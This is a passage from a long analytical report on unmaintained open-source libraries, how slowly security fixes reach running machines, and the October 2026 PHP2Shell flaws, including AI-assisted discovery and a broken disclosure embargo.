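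According to Debian, people kept finding flaws in libxml2 during 2026, including some in version 2.15.4. In mid-November Debian still listed two libxslt flaws as open in Debian 13, one of which Chavero's release had fixed a year before. Some users would rather remove the code. In October 2025, *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* (Freed and Röttsches, 2025) announced that Google's Chrome planned to drop XSLT, the feature that libxslt provides.

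The two-year rule that Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues used would have recorded none of this, because libxslt was without a maintainer for only months. Fame also played a significant part. The press covered libxml2's trouble and Apple's engineers had a reason to help, while a calendar add-on that loses its author gets neither press coverage nor engineers with a reason to help.

#### Working on a library after hours

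Known flaws can also stay unfixed in a library that has a willing maintainer. libexpat, the other widely used XML library written in C, has depended for about ten years on the spare time of Sebastian Pipping, a software engineer with a regular job elsewhere. Pipping (2026), in *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich*, reports that the city began paying him in August to work on it for up to six months. The project was coming out of what he calls a "security vacation" and had five known flaws without a fix. He invited people to search for more while he was employed to repair them, but noted that reports might still have to wait.

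Libraries with only one active person are common. In 156 of the projects Nesbitt classes as dormant, exactly one person had used their permission to change the code in the past year. This is why he worries more about the dormant group than the dead one. If that person quits, the project joins the dead group without any public event. Surveys of maintainers, such as the Linux Foundation's on burnout, reach only people who still answer, so they give a better idea of who may leave next than of how many have left.

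Part of the problem is that funding is very uneven. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery that compares two open-source organisations. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. Apache is still far richer than most of the projects Nesbitt counted, which belong to no foundation and have no accounts to compare.

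### Handing a project to a stranger

The obvious remedy for a missing maintainer, finding a new one, is risky. Whoever takes over a widely used library can put code on every machine that installs its updates, and a tired volunteer has few ways to check who is offering to help.

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, is the best-known case. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in useful patches, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained in public that the project was moving too slowly and Collin should accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 published two releases containing a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March while investigating why logins on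 a test machine took about half a second too long. Most users had not yet received the affected versions.

By every measure described above, XZ Utils was doing better after Jia Tan arrived, with more people, more commits and more frequent releases. But Jia Tan was an attacker, and complaints about slow maintenance, which would be fair for thousands of projects, had helped him get in.

The same thing happened faster on npm in 2018. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package* (2024), the owner of a package called event-stream unknowingly handed it to a malicious developer, who changed it to steal cryptocurrency. Attackers also take over packages through stolen accounts. Black Duck reports that 34% of the malicious packages it has identified were hijacked, meaning they were legitimate until an attacker got control, but it doesn't separate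 abandoned packages from the rest.

Registries therefore have good reason to be slow about reassigning an abandoned package name, but the flaws remain while they wait. Nesbitt points out that their policies mostly assume a volunteer wants to own the package, when users often need only one repair. Linux distributors such as Debian routinely make such repairs, but the registries for individual programming languages have nobody with that job. A registry that could publish one reviewed fix would not have to give a stranger permanent control, but it would need reviewers and somebody to pay them.

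### Running copies

These studies count packages, repositories or audited products. Nobody has published the share of running copies that can't be fixed, which is the figure that matters most to the people who run the software.

The share of packages with no maintainer can be very different from the share of running copies that get no fixes. Suppose 12 of 100 libraries have no maintainer, and each of those runs on 1,000 machines while each of the other 88 runs on 100,000. Then only 12,000 of the 8,812,000 running copies, about 0.1%, belong to an abandoned project. If a quarter of the copies of the maintained libraries are old versions that no longer get fixes, the number that get no fixes rises to 2,212,000, or 25%. A count of packages would give 12% in both cases.

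Download numbers don't measure how much software is in use. One company's automatic tests may download the same package thousands of times a week, while a discontinued router that shipped with a copy will never download it again. Both Nesbitt's selection of important packages and Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues' cut-off of 10,000 downloads favour software that people are still building into new products, so they mostly miss the oldest equipment.

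A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, would help in estimating how much software in use is unmaintained. The United States and the European Union both require one in some cases, but Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with one. Where a list exists, it doesn't show whether anybody maintains the components. Finding that out would mean combining the list with data like Nesbitt's and checking whether the installed version, as well as the project, is still maintained.

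A proper estimate would start from a random sample of machines, including home routers and factory controllers. For each component, researchers would record the version and find out whether anybody would publish a fix for it and whether the owner could install that fix. A waterworks that can't shut down its only pump for an update belongs in the total too. Researchers can already do part of this remotely, because many websites reveal their PHP version and some devices on the internet identify their make and model to anyone who connects.

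## How long a fix takes to reach running machines

Even when software has a diligent maintainer, a fix can take years to reach the machines running it. Someone has to write the fix, the project has to release it, the makers of products that include the software have to adopt the new version, and owners have to install the updated product.

Researchers have measured the first and last steps fairly well. For the two in between, there are examples and counts but hardly any figures for the typical delay. No published study follows a large set of flaws from report to installation, so the typical total delay is unknown. Adding up the separate medians wouldn't give it, because they come from different software and different people.

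### From report to fix

Open-source maintainers often fix a flaw quickly once they accept that it is one. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 369 reports about npm packages, where the median time from report to fix was 11 days. For 1,396 reports about Python packages, the median was about two months, and 41% of those fixes came after the flaw was public.

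Their own study is about the slow cases. They took 20,951 CVEs that had left a trace on GitHub, such as a bug report or a code change, before appearing in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs. For 3,228 of them (15.4%), at least a year passed between the first trace and publication. The researchers reconstructed the history of 94 of these, spending about three hours on each.

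In that sample, the median time to patch a flaw was 9 days, while the median time to publish the flaw was 619. In 65 of the 94 cases, the project's public code contained a fix before the database had an entry for the flaw.

The 9-day figure understates how long fixes take, because it includes only flaws with a known patch date. For 22 of the 94 cases, the researchers found a report but no evidence of a patch. Some of those projects may have fixed the flaw without mentioning it, and others never fixed it. Sixteen of the 94 cases involved inactive projects. One was wtcms, a small website program. Somebody reported a flaw in it in September 2019 and got no reply. The flaw became public two years later and still had no patch when the researchers looked.

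Active projects can be slow too. In 27 cases the maintainers gave the report a low priority, worked on other things or doubted that it described a vulnerability. The developers of Glances, a tool for monitoring a computer's workload, acknowledged a report in February 2017 and scheduled the fix for their next version, but kept postponing it until July 2021. A library that helps other programs deliver updates safely had a first patch in June 2019 but nobody to write the tests for it. The project manager suggested "Maybe an intern", and the fix went in four months later.

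In ten more cases, the fixes didn't fully work. For one file-transfer program, a contributor submitted a change in July 2019, two days after the report, but another contributor could still reproduce the flaw in December 2020. Anyone who had installed the first fix would have had to update again.

The study's data end in July 2024, before AI multiplied the number of reports. AI tools now write some of the patches, which should shorten this stage, but a maintainer with hundreds of reports may postpone more of them, as the developers of Glances did.

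### Between the fix and the products that need it

Releases often lag behind a project's main code. In the MDASH pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached a release. When a project supports several versions at once, the maintainer must also copy the fix into each of them, and the backport gaps mentioned earlier arise at this step.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, told Bressers that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Many of the changes he found cited the project's own security advisory. Nisimi blames how projects organise their releases. Copying fixes is mostly manual work, and small teams would rather spend the time on features. Some had set up a label to start the copying automatically, but forgot to use it or found that it didn't work.

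Nisimi scanned public projects at scale and got results "in the thousands", including serious flaws in popular software. That figure counts apparent gaps but doesn't measure how long they last. It probably includes some versions that the project has quietly stopped supporting, since, as he points out, only the maintainers know which ones still get fixes. But even a short gap is dangerous, because the fix is public while the newest release still contains the flaw.

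The next delay is the time other makers take to adopt the new release. The 619 days matter because many of these makers learn of a security fix from its CVE record. A project may have announced the fix much earlier in its release notes, but a router maker with hundreds of components is unlikely to read the notes for every one.

*The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), a post by the software company Chainguard on the security news site The Hacker News, reports that the company has been collecting AI-found flaws since June and had more than 40,000 findings in over 500 projects. The first 50 it chose to publish had all been fixed in the projects' current code, in some cases years ago, but the projects had not requested CVEs for them. Security scanners therefore did not report the flaws, although old versions containing them were still widely used. Chainguard says a large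 share of its findings affect only old versions, because the models examine the software people run.

Chainguard adds that projects typically won't accept a fix for an old version, and it thinks they are right, since they rewrote the code long ago and users can upgrade. That is reasonable for a project with little time, but it leaves users who can't upgrade without a fix from the project, even though the flaw counts as fixed at source. Chainguard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells maintained versions of open-source software, but its account is consistent with Black Duck's finding that 41% of the components in commercial products were ten or more versions behind.

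Neither source gives the delay in days. Debian took 88 days to adopt wolfSSL's fix, but that is a single case from a distributor that publishes its dates, which makers of routers and other small devices rarely do.

### From availability to installation

There is a lot of data on this last stage, nearly all of it from companies and other large organisations. The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used ought to be the most urgent, but across 13,000 organisations, 26% of them were fully fixed, down from 38%.

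Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* has a longer series. Qualys sells software that scans an organisation's machines for known flaws, and it supplied part of Verizon's data. It counted each flaw on each machine separately and followed it from the day CISA added the flaw to its list. The table gives the share still open in each of four years, each running from November to October.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
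|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Verizon found 26% of the flaws fully fixed, while Qualys found 91% closed after a year, probably mostly because Verizon counts flaws and Qualys counts each affected computer separately. If a hospital has a flaw on 100 computers and patches 91 of them, Qualys records 91 repairs and 9 open cases, while Verizon doesn't count the flaw as fully fixed. Verizon's figure is more useful for judging whether an attacker still has a way in, and Qualys's for planning the remaining work.

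The 9% still open after a year came to about 47 million cases, and few were still being fixed. Between day 280 and day 364, the share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. Qualys puts this down to old systems, unclear ownership, and machines too important to interrupt. Flaws that CISA listed late in the period had less time to be counted among these long-open cases, so the real share may be somewhat higher.

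Speed also depends heavily on the type of machine. Among 52 well-documented flaws that attackers had used, the median time for a fix to reach office computers and their programs was usually under 14 days, because organisations update these automatically. It was 232 days for the operating system in many Cisco network devices and 125 days for Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications. When a network appliance bundles other software, such as PHP, its owner must also wait for the appliance's maker to supply the fix. Factories and utilities can seldom stop a machine just to update it.

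All of these organisations pay somebody to look for unpatched machines. A family with an old router or a club with a website doesn't, so the unpatched share across all machines in use is almost certainly higher than 9%.

### What a median hides

Among the cases that Qualys's customers closed, the median time from detection to repair was 9 days, the same as the year before, when far fewer cases stayed open. The median can hold steady while more cases stay open because it includes only closed cases.

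Suppose a firm has ten servers with the same flaw. It patches six after 9 days, two after 30 days and one after 90 days, and never patches the last. Among the nine patched servers, the median time to patch is 9 days and the mean is 22.7 days. If the firm had patched only the first six, the median for those six would still be 9 days, but the mean would fall to 9 days. Judged by the mean, the firm would seem to have improved, even though it would have four unpatched servers instead of one.

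Between the last two years of Qualys's records, the mean time to close a case fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, but the share of cases closed also fell, from 96.4% to 91.1%. Qualys takes the shorter mean as a sign that organisations worked faster. Some of the drop could come from leaving out the machines that are hardest to fix, because unfinished cases don't count towards the mean.

Counting exposure in machine-days avoids the problem. In the first version of the example, the nine patched servers were exposed for a total of 204 machine-days, while the tenth adds 365 in the first year. The tenth server therefore accounts for 64% of the firm's exposure that year, and all of it the year after. Qualys did this calculation for Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers exploited with malicious documents in 2022. For an average organisation with about 400 affected machines, about 44%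 of the exposure came after the median organisation had finished patching. Another 36% came in the month before the flaw was public.

### More patches to install

Organisations had been patching faster for three years before the setback in 2024–25. The typical organisation then had roughly 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier. Verizon wrote that there were often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Neither Verizon nor Qualys blames carelessness. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still.

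Qualys's workload figures fit that account. The number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list rose 78% in a year, to 527 million, while the number of organisations Qualys covers grew only modestly. Customers fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before, but these early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all cases.

Spending more hardly changes the share of cases that organisations fix in the first week. In all four years, about 58% to 64% of cases were still open a week after a scan first detected them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports Verizon's suggestion that this may be a limit, a kind of "speed of light", for patching that relies on people to approve and schedule it. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching and so benefits from the conclusion that only automation can help. Still, the short delays on automatically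 updated office computers support that conclusion.

These data predate the surge in flaws found by AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company's total for October 2026 alone exceeded that of any earlier full year. Microsoft combines the fixes for each version of Windows into one monthly package, so installing them takes about as long as before. But a package with more fixes changes more code, and if one change breaks an accounting program, the administrator generally can't leave out that change and keep the rest.

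The main good reason to delay an update is that it might fail. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained new detection settings, not a patch, and it installed automatically, so owners had no chance to test it. To limit the damage from a faulty update, careful organisations try it on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Qualys lists this testing among the reasons so many cases remain unpatched for the first week. Skipping the test would give attackers less time but cause more outages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to recover from a failed update.

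### When attacks begin

The most often quoted measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit a flaw, published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

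The mean is misleading here for the opposite reason to the one above, because a few very early attacks can pull it down. If attackers use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days, although owners had time to patch nine of the ten. Real gaps can be that large. For example, Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before it became public. The Mandiant figure also covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority of all flaws.

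VulnCheck's counts are more useful because they include the spread. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks the 495 exploited flaws down by their age when the first evidence of an attack appeared:

| Age of the flaw at the first known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked by the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
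| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

An owner who always patched within a month of publication would have patched 304 of these flaws (61%) before the first known attack. Patching within a year would have been enough for 148 (30%). These counts assume that a patch existed on the day of publication. They also use the first attack that anybody noticed, and attackers may have been using some of the older flaws for years before that. However, a late patch still protects a machine that attackers haven't reached yet.

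Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days from publication to CISA's list in 2025, down from 8.5 and much shorter than VulnCheck's median of 80 days. The two medians probably differ because Rapid7, another security company, looks mainly at newly published flaws, while VulnCheck includes flaws of any age. Both are probably right about the flaws they count. Attackers use some flaws almost at once, some after years, and others in between, so one number can't describe them all.

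Qualys compared how quickly organisations patched 52 well-documented flaws with how quickly attackers exploited them. Attackers had used 26 of the flaws before publication and another three on the day itself, so no organisation could have patched those in time. Of the other 23, the average organisation patched only about six before the first attack. Attackers took 71 days to exploit the WebLogic flaw, and the average organisation took 242 to patch it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to organisations, because their averages include the slowest machines while the attackers' time is that of the first attack. It also covers only flaws that drew a lot of attention. Counting the slowest machines is still fair, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

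The effects of slow patching now appear in breach statistics. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were the starting point of 31% of the breaches in its data, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The data are from 2025, before the newest AI models.

CISA has responded by asking for faster patching, in some cases within three days. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, thinks this makes sense given how early many attacks begin. But most organisations take far longer than three days, and CISA's list covers only some of the flaws under attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, which runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, saw attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws. Only 12 of those were on CISA's list, so an organisation that patches by the list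 alone would leave the other 49 for later.

### When the patch never comes

Most of this advice is about faster patching, which doesn't help machines that can't be patched. Their exposure depends only on the attackers, and it grows with every published flaw.

Suppose researchers publish 20 flaws a year in the software on an office server. If the owner installs each fix after 43 days, the server has about two known flaws at any moment (20 × 43/365). An identical server whose version has reached end of life gets no more fixes, so it has 100 known flaws after five years. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the maintained server has about seven at any moment, and the other has 300 after five years. If attackers use 1.4% of published flaws, VulnCheck's ratio for the first half of 2026, about four of those 300 have known attacks. The expected number on the maintained server is about 0.1 at any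 moment.

The discovery rates are invented, and the number of exploited flaws may not rise as fast as the number published. In the first half of 2026, published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers' interest in a flaw may also fade. According to the blog post *2026 dbir ai as catalyst*, Verizon found that the chance of seeing attackers use a flaw again falls by about half at 30 days. But 55 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were more than four years old at the first known attack, so owners can't assume old flaws are safe.

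Faster discovery therefore leaves a maintained server with a few more unpatched flaws at a time, but its software improves as developers fix them. On an unmaintained server, the list of publicly known flaws only grows, and the owner benefits only if one of those flaws persuades them to isolate or retire the machine. Owners can often do that before anyone publishes a flaw, because many vendors announce a version's end-of-life date years ahead.

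## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that were more than a decade old. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker without a password run commands on a web server, and the developers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, became known as PHP2Shell. The project patched only the versions it still supported, so owners of older versions learned of the danger on the same day as everyone else but had no official patch.

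### Two years without a fix

On the day of the release, the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, published a history of the larger flaw, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). According to this history, the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code in 2024, the first outside audit in years. A developer fixing one of the problems it found noticed signs of a deeper one. The team could imagine how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a practical way to do so, and bugs with obvious effects took priority.

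The security team drafted several repairs, each with a serious drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another risked giving attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to many add-ons written by other people. The team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong repair, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's way of making decisions and its lack of people.

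AI-assisted research ended the delay. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Fixing it then became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, within the usual 90-day deadline.

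So the PHP team already knew about the mistake, and learned in August that an attacker could use it. Showing that a known flaw is exploitable may be as valuable to a busy maintainer as finding a new one. Many of the slow repairs described earlier, such as the one the Glances developers postponed for four years, also began with a report that seemed low priority. But a demonstration can change priorities only if someone still maintains the software.

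The case also gives some evidence on whether separate searchers find the same flaws. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that maintains patched versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same flaw that night using its own tools, a leading AI model and only a basic instruction to look for bad flaws in PHP. These finds were not fully independent, because the tip narrowed the search a great deal and Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme. Still, several teams found the same old flaw within ten weeks, and attackers with similar models would probably have found it before long. However, the Foundation had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, and in its account it does not credit that scan with finding this flaw.

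### Who was there to write the patch

Very few people are paid to look after PHP's security, and most of those the Foundation names started recently. The Foundation created its Ecosystem Security Team in May 2026. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to sort security reports and fix the flaws, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make the code harder to attack. Neither would have been there to help if Calif had sent its report a year earlier.

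The PHP security team had plenty of other work. Between 1 July and the middle of October, it published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published flaw. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes each decision and works on each patch. The repair eventually took up weekends and nights. On the morning of the release, Scherzer added the fixes to the public code at 6:30 after four hours' sleep, as he told PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

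The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its funding. It has also begun to let the security team decide by majority, which may matter as much as the new staff because in 2024 the team had several possible patches and could not agree on one.

### How the secret got out

The project planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. Close to 100 companies and distributors knew in advance so that they could have repaired versions ready for their users at the same time. The arrangement broke down two days before that date.

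*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0. No technical details had circulated yet. The Foundation brought its public announcement forward and moved the release to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. It decided against releasing immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped others who were trying to build an attack.

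Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, adds an anonymous post on Hacker News and a public confirmation by the security company watchTowr, which posted both CVE numbers. He thinks the rumours were right about how bad the flaws were but wrong about most of what an owner needed to know. People kept recommending a single settings change as the cure and did not mention the measure that would have helped. Bad advice like this does the most harm to owners of old versions, because they have no patch coming and may rely on a useless workaround for years, whereas an owner who can patch the next day relies on it only overnight.

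The last break in the embargo came at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release, when Chainguard, which had the patch, published repaired versions of PHP for anyone to download. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while all other users were still waiting for it. Lorenc replied that several security companies had already confirmed attacks, that much of the news was public, and that the flaw had been easy to find. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, answered that the companies had reported only probes and attempts. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes both men and sides with Adermann, because somebody is always probing.

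Lorenc's argument that the flaw was easy to find is harder to dismiss. If one night and a basic instruction are enough to find it, keeping it secret among a hundred companies protects users for days at most. But that is a reason to shorten the wait for everybody, and Chainguard shortened it only for people who could use its versions, leaving everyone else exposed for longer to anyone who had read the fix.

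Nobody has proposed an easy solution to this problem. Giving more companies advance notice lets more users patch on the first day, but it also means more people could leak the flaws.

### Attempts before the fix

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before the patches were released, but none is known to have succeeded by then. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers, saw its first attempt on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

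The attempt Amazon detected came three days before the public leak. A criminal may have found the flaw independently, as people who favour publishing everything would expect. Someone may also have heard about it from one of the companies preparing patches, or may have been testing. The date alone does not show which explanation is right. The first two support opposite conclusions about disclosure, since an attack by someone who learned of the flaw through the disclosure process would be a harm caused by that process.

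*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many owners did this as a precaution. Taking a site offline is the crudest form of containment and works on any version of PHP, but few owners can keep a site down for longer than a day or two.

### Supported versions

The project released fixes for PHP 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5. The process worked very well for sites on those versions that a hosting company maintained. According to *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026), Reclaim Hosting, which hosts many sites for universities, patched all its shared and managed servers within a day and saw no sign of a successful attack. Customers who ran PHP on its cloud service had to move to a repaired version themselves. InfoQ reports that operators elsewhere spent the day working out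 whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether they had received it.

Two days after the October release, a third, related flaw became public. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation said the flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix to a routine release. That release was due on 19 November, nearly four weeks after the flaw became public. On that day PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of the repairs completed the October fix, which had left part of the PHP2Shell problem open (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Owners who installed the October update immediately were therefore still partly exposed for 29 days.

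### Versions past end of life

OffSeq lists every PHP version from 5.4 onwards as affected, but the PHP project released no fixes for 8.1 and older. Many sites run those versions. In August 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys surveyed WordPress sites, which run on PHP. Among those that reveal their PHP version, about 30% were on a current patch and more than 20% were on PHP 7.4, which has had no fixes from the project since November 2022.

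Greig reports two other estimates, which differ widely. An analysis by VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15%, reported a version past end of life. Cisco's security researchers at Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might get no patch. Many servers hide their version, and VirusTotal could count as old only those that show it, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. If about 1.5 million of the addresses showed their version, 758,000 would be half of them. One address can also serve hundreds of websites, so none of these figures is a count of sites.

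Other vendors patched some PHP versions that the project did not. CloudLinux, which sells software and support to hosting companies, released repaired packages for every version from 5.2 to 8.5 by 20:55 UTC on the day of the project's own release, about seven hours after it (CloudLinux's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026)). Its TuxCare service, which sells fixes for operating systems past end of life, had also repaired PHP in several old Linux distributions, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04. Repairs for Debian 10 and 11 were in progress.

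Hosting companies handled old PHP versions differently. Upsun patched 8.2 and later first and planned to patch 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 next, and in the meantime it filtered traffic before it reached sites on those versions (Upsun's *Critical PHP security patches*). Its customers did not have to do anything. Reclaim moved its managed sites from old versions to 8.2. This got them the fix quickly, but PHP's security support for 8.2 is scheduled to end on 31 December 2026, so those sites will need to move again within about ten weeks.

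Whether an old site got a fix therefore depended much more on who ran the server than on its PHP version. A club with a good managed host may never have known its site was in danger. A small firm running PHP 7.4 on its own server, without a support contract, had to upgrade to a supported version or stay exposed. Upgrading can be difficult when the site relies on an add-on that nobody has updated for newer versions of PHP.

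Backports also make progress hard to measure. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts hourly how many servers report a patched version, and treats 8.1 and older as having no official fix. But a server running CloudLinux's patched copy of PHP 7.4.33 would normally still report 7.4.33, just as an unpatched server does. Counts based on reported versions therefore overstate how many servers are exposed, especially among the oldest versions.

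### PHP inside other products

PHP also runs in products that few people think of as web servers. Security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out in a Substack note in late October that it is in twelve-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and many company appliances whose makers designed a web control page between about 2000 and 2015. Owners of these devices cannot update PHP themselves and have to wait for the maker to do it.

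This dependence is normal for network appliances. The security company Eclypsium looked at 38 advisories about exploited flaws in them and found that 33 (87%) concerned components bundled into the product, as PHP might be. Most of these flaws were therefore shared with other products, and their details could be public well before the appliance had an update.

Sanabria considers these devices low risk if strangers cannot reach them, and advises owners to patch public websites first. This seems right for a storage box whose control page opens only from inside the office. It is less reassuring for a router whose control page anyone on the internet can load, and the maker of a twelve-year-old router has probably stopped issuing updates. Owners who know the setting exists can switch off outside access to the page in a few minutes.

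### Damage in the following weeks

The attacks were numerous and mostly failed. GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines around the world, had counted 414 attacking addresses and about 209,000 attempts by 28 October (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Two attempts succeeded, both on the 28th from the same address and against GreyNoise's vulnerable decoys. CrowdSec, a company whose customers share data on attacks, saw 1,187 addresses in the first five days. The number of new addresses held at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded on 30 October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

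A few days later, a headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack that "ravages servers". The counts from GreyNoise and CrowdSec don't support that description for October. CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, two days before GreyNoise saw its first successful attack, so being on that list is also weak evidence of break-ins.

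Luck played a large part in the low numbers, which CrowdSec explains by the lack of any public attack program that works reliably against PHP's default setup. Sanabria says that Calif and Trail of Bits have working ones but have not released them, and he expected somebody else to build one sooner or later. Decoys are also better at catching indiscriminate attacks than at catching a careful intruder who picks one company. The data stop after a week, whereas attackers often take months to start using a flaw.

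### Whether publishing helped

One reading is that AI discovery forced the repair of a dangerous flaw that people had left alone for two years, and the dates support it. The team knew about the problem in 2024, had a working attack in August 2026 and had a fix in October. Several other groups found the same flaw in the meantime. Without Calif's report, the repair might have stalled again, and the first demonstration could have come from a criminal.

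The other reading, which is also true, is that publication exposed hundreds of thousands of servers that the project did not intend to repair. Before October, an attacker would have needed to discover the flaw to break into a site on PHP 7.4. Afterwards, the attacker had a description, a video and the fix to work from. The project could not have avoided this by keeping quiet, because PHP's code is public and anybody can compare the repaired version with the old one.

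The earlier threshold test gives a rough estimate of whether publishing reduced break-ins. If half of all affected machines never get a patch, as Talos suggested, publishing reduces break-ins only if attackers were more than half as likely to use the flaw without publication as with it. That is plausible given how many teams found the flaw in ten weeks, though all of them were deliberately looking at PHP and some had access to restricted models. Even if publishing reduced break-ins overall, nearly all the benefit went to owners who could patch, while the extra risk fell mainly on those who could not.

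Publicity reduced that risk, though under the test its effects count only if they protect the machine. Nearly four hours before PHP released its fix, CrowdSec had a filter that blocked the attack, and such a filter works just as well in front of PHP 7.4. Hosts moved old sites to newer versions in a day, after years in which nobody had done so. None of this could have happened while the flaw was secret, and it happened because PHP runs most of the web. Companies could therefore earn money by repairing versions the project had dropped, and governments and newspapers told everyone to act. A flaw in an add-on with 40,000 users would attract the same attackers, but there would probably be no filter on the first morning and no company selling a backport by the evening.

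## Industrial control systems and embedded devices

The computers inside pumps, boilers and hospital equipment are harder to interrupt than the PHP sites, most of which had an owner or a hosting company that could restart them at any hour. These computers are embedded devices, meaning they are built into a machine to do one job, as are the computers in office printers and heating controllers. Embedded devices that run physical equipment are also part of operational technology. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that opens valves and starts motors.

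### Why fixes rarely get installed

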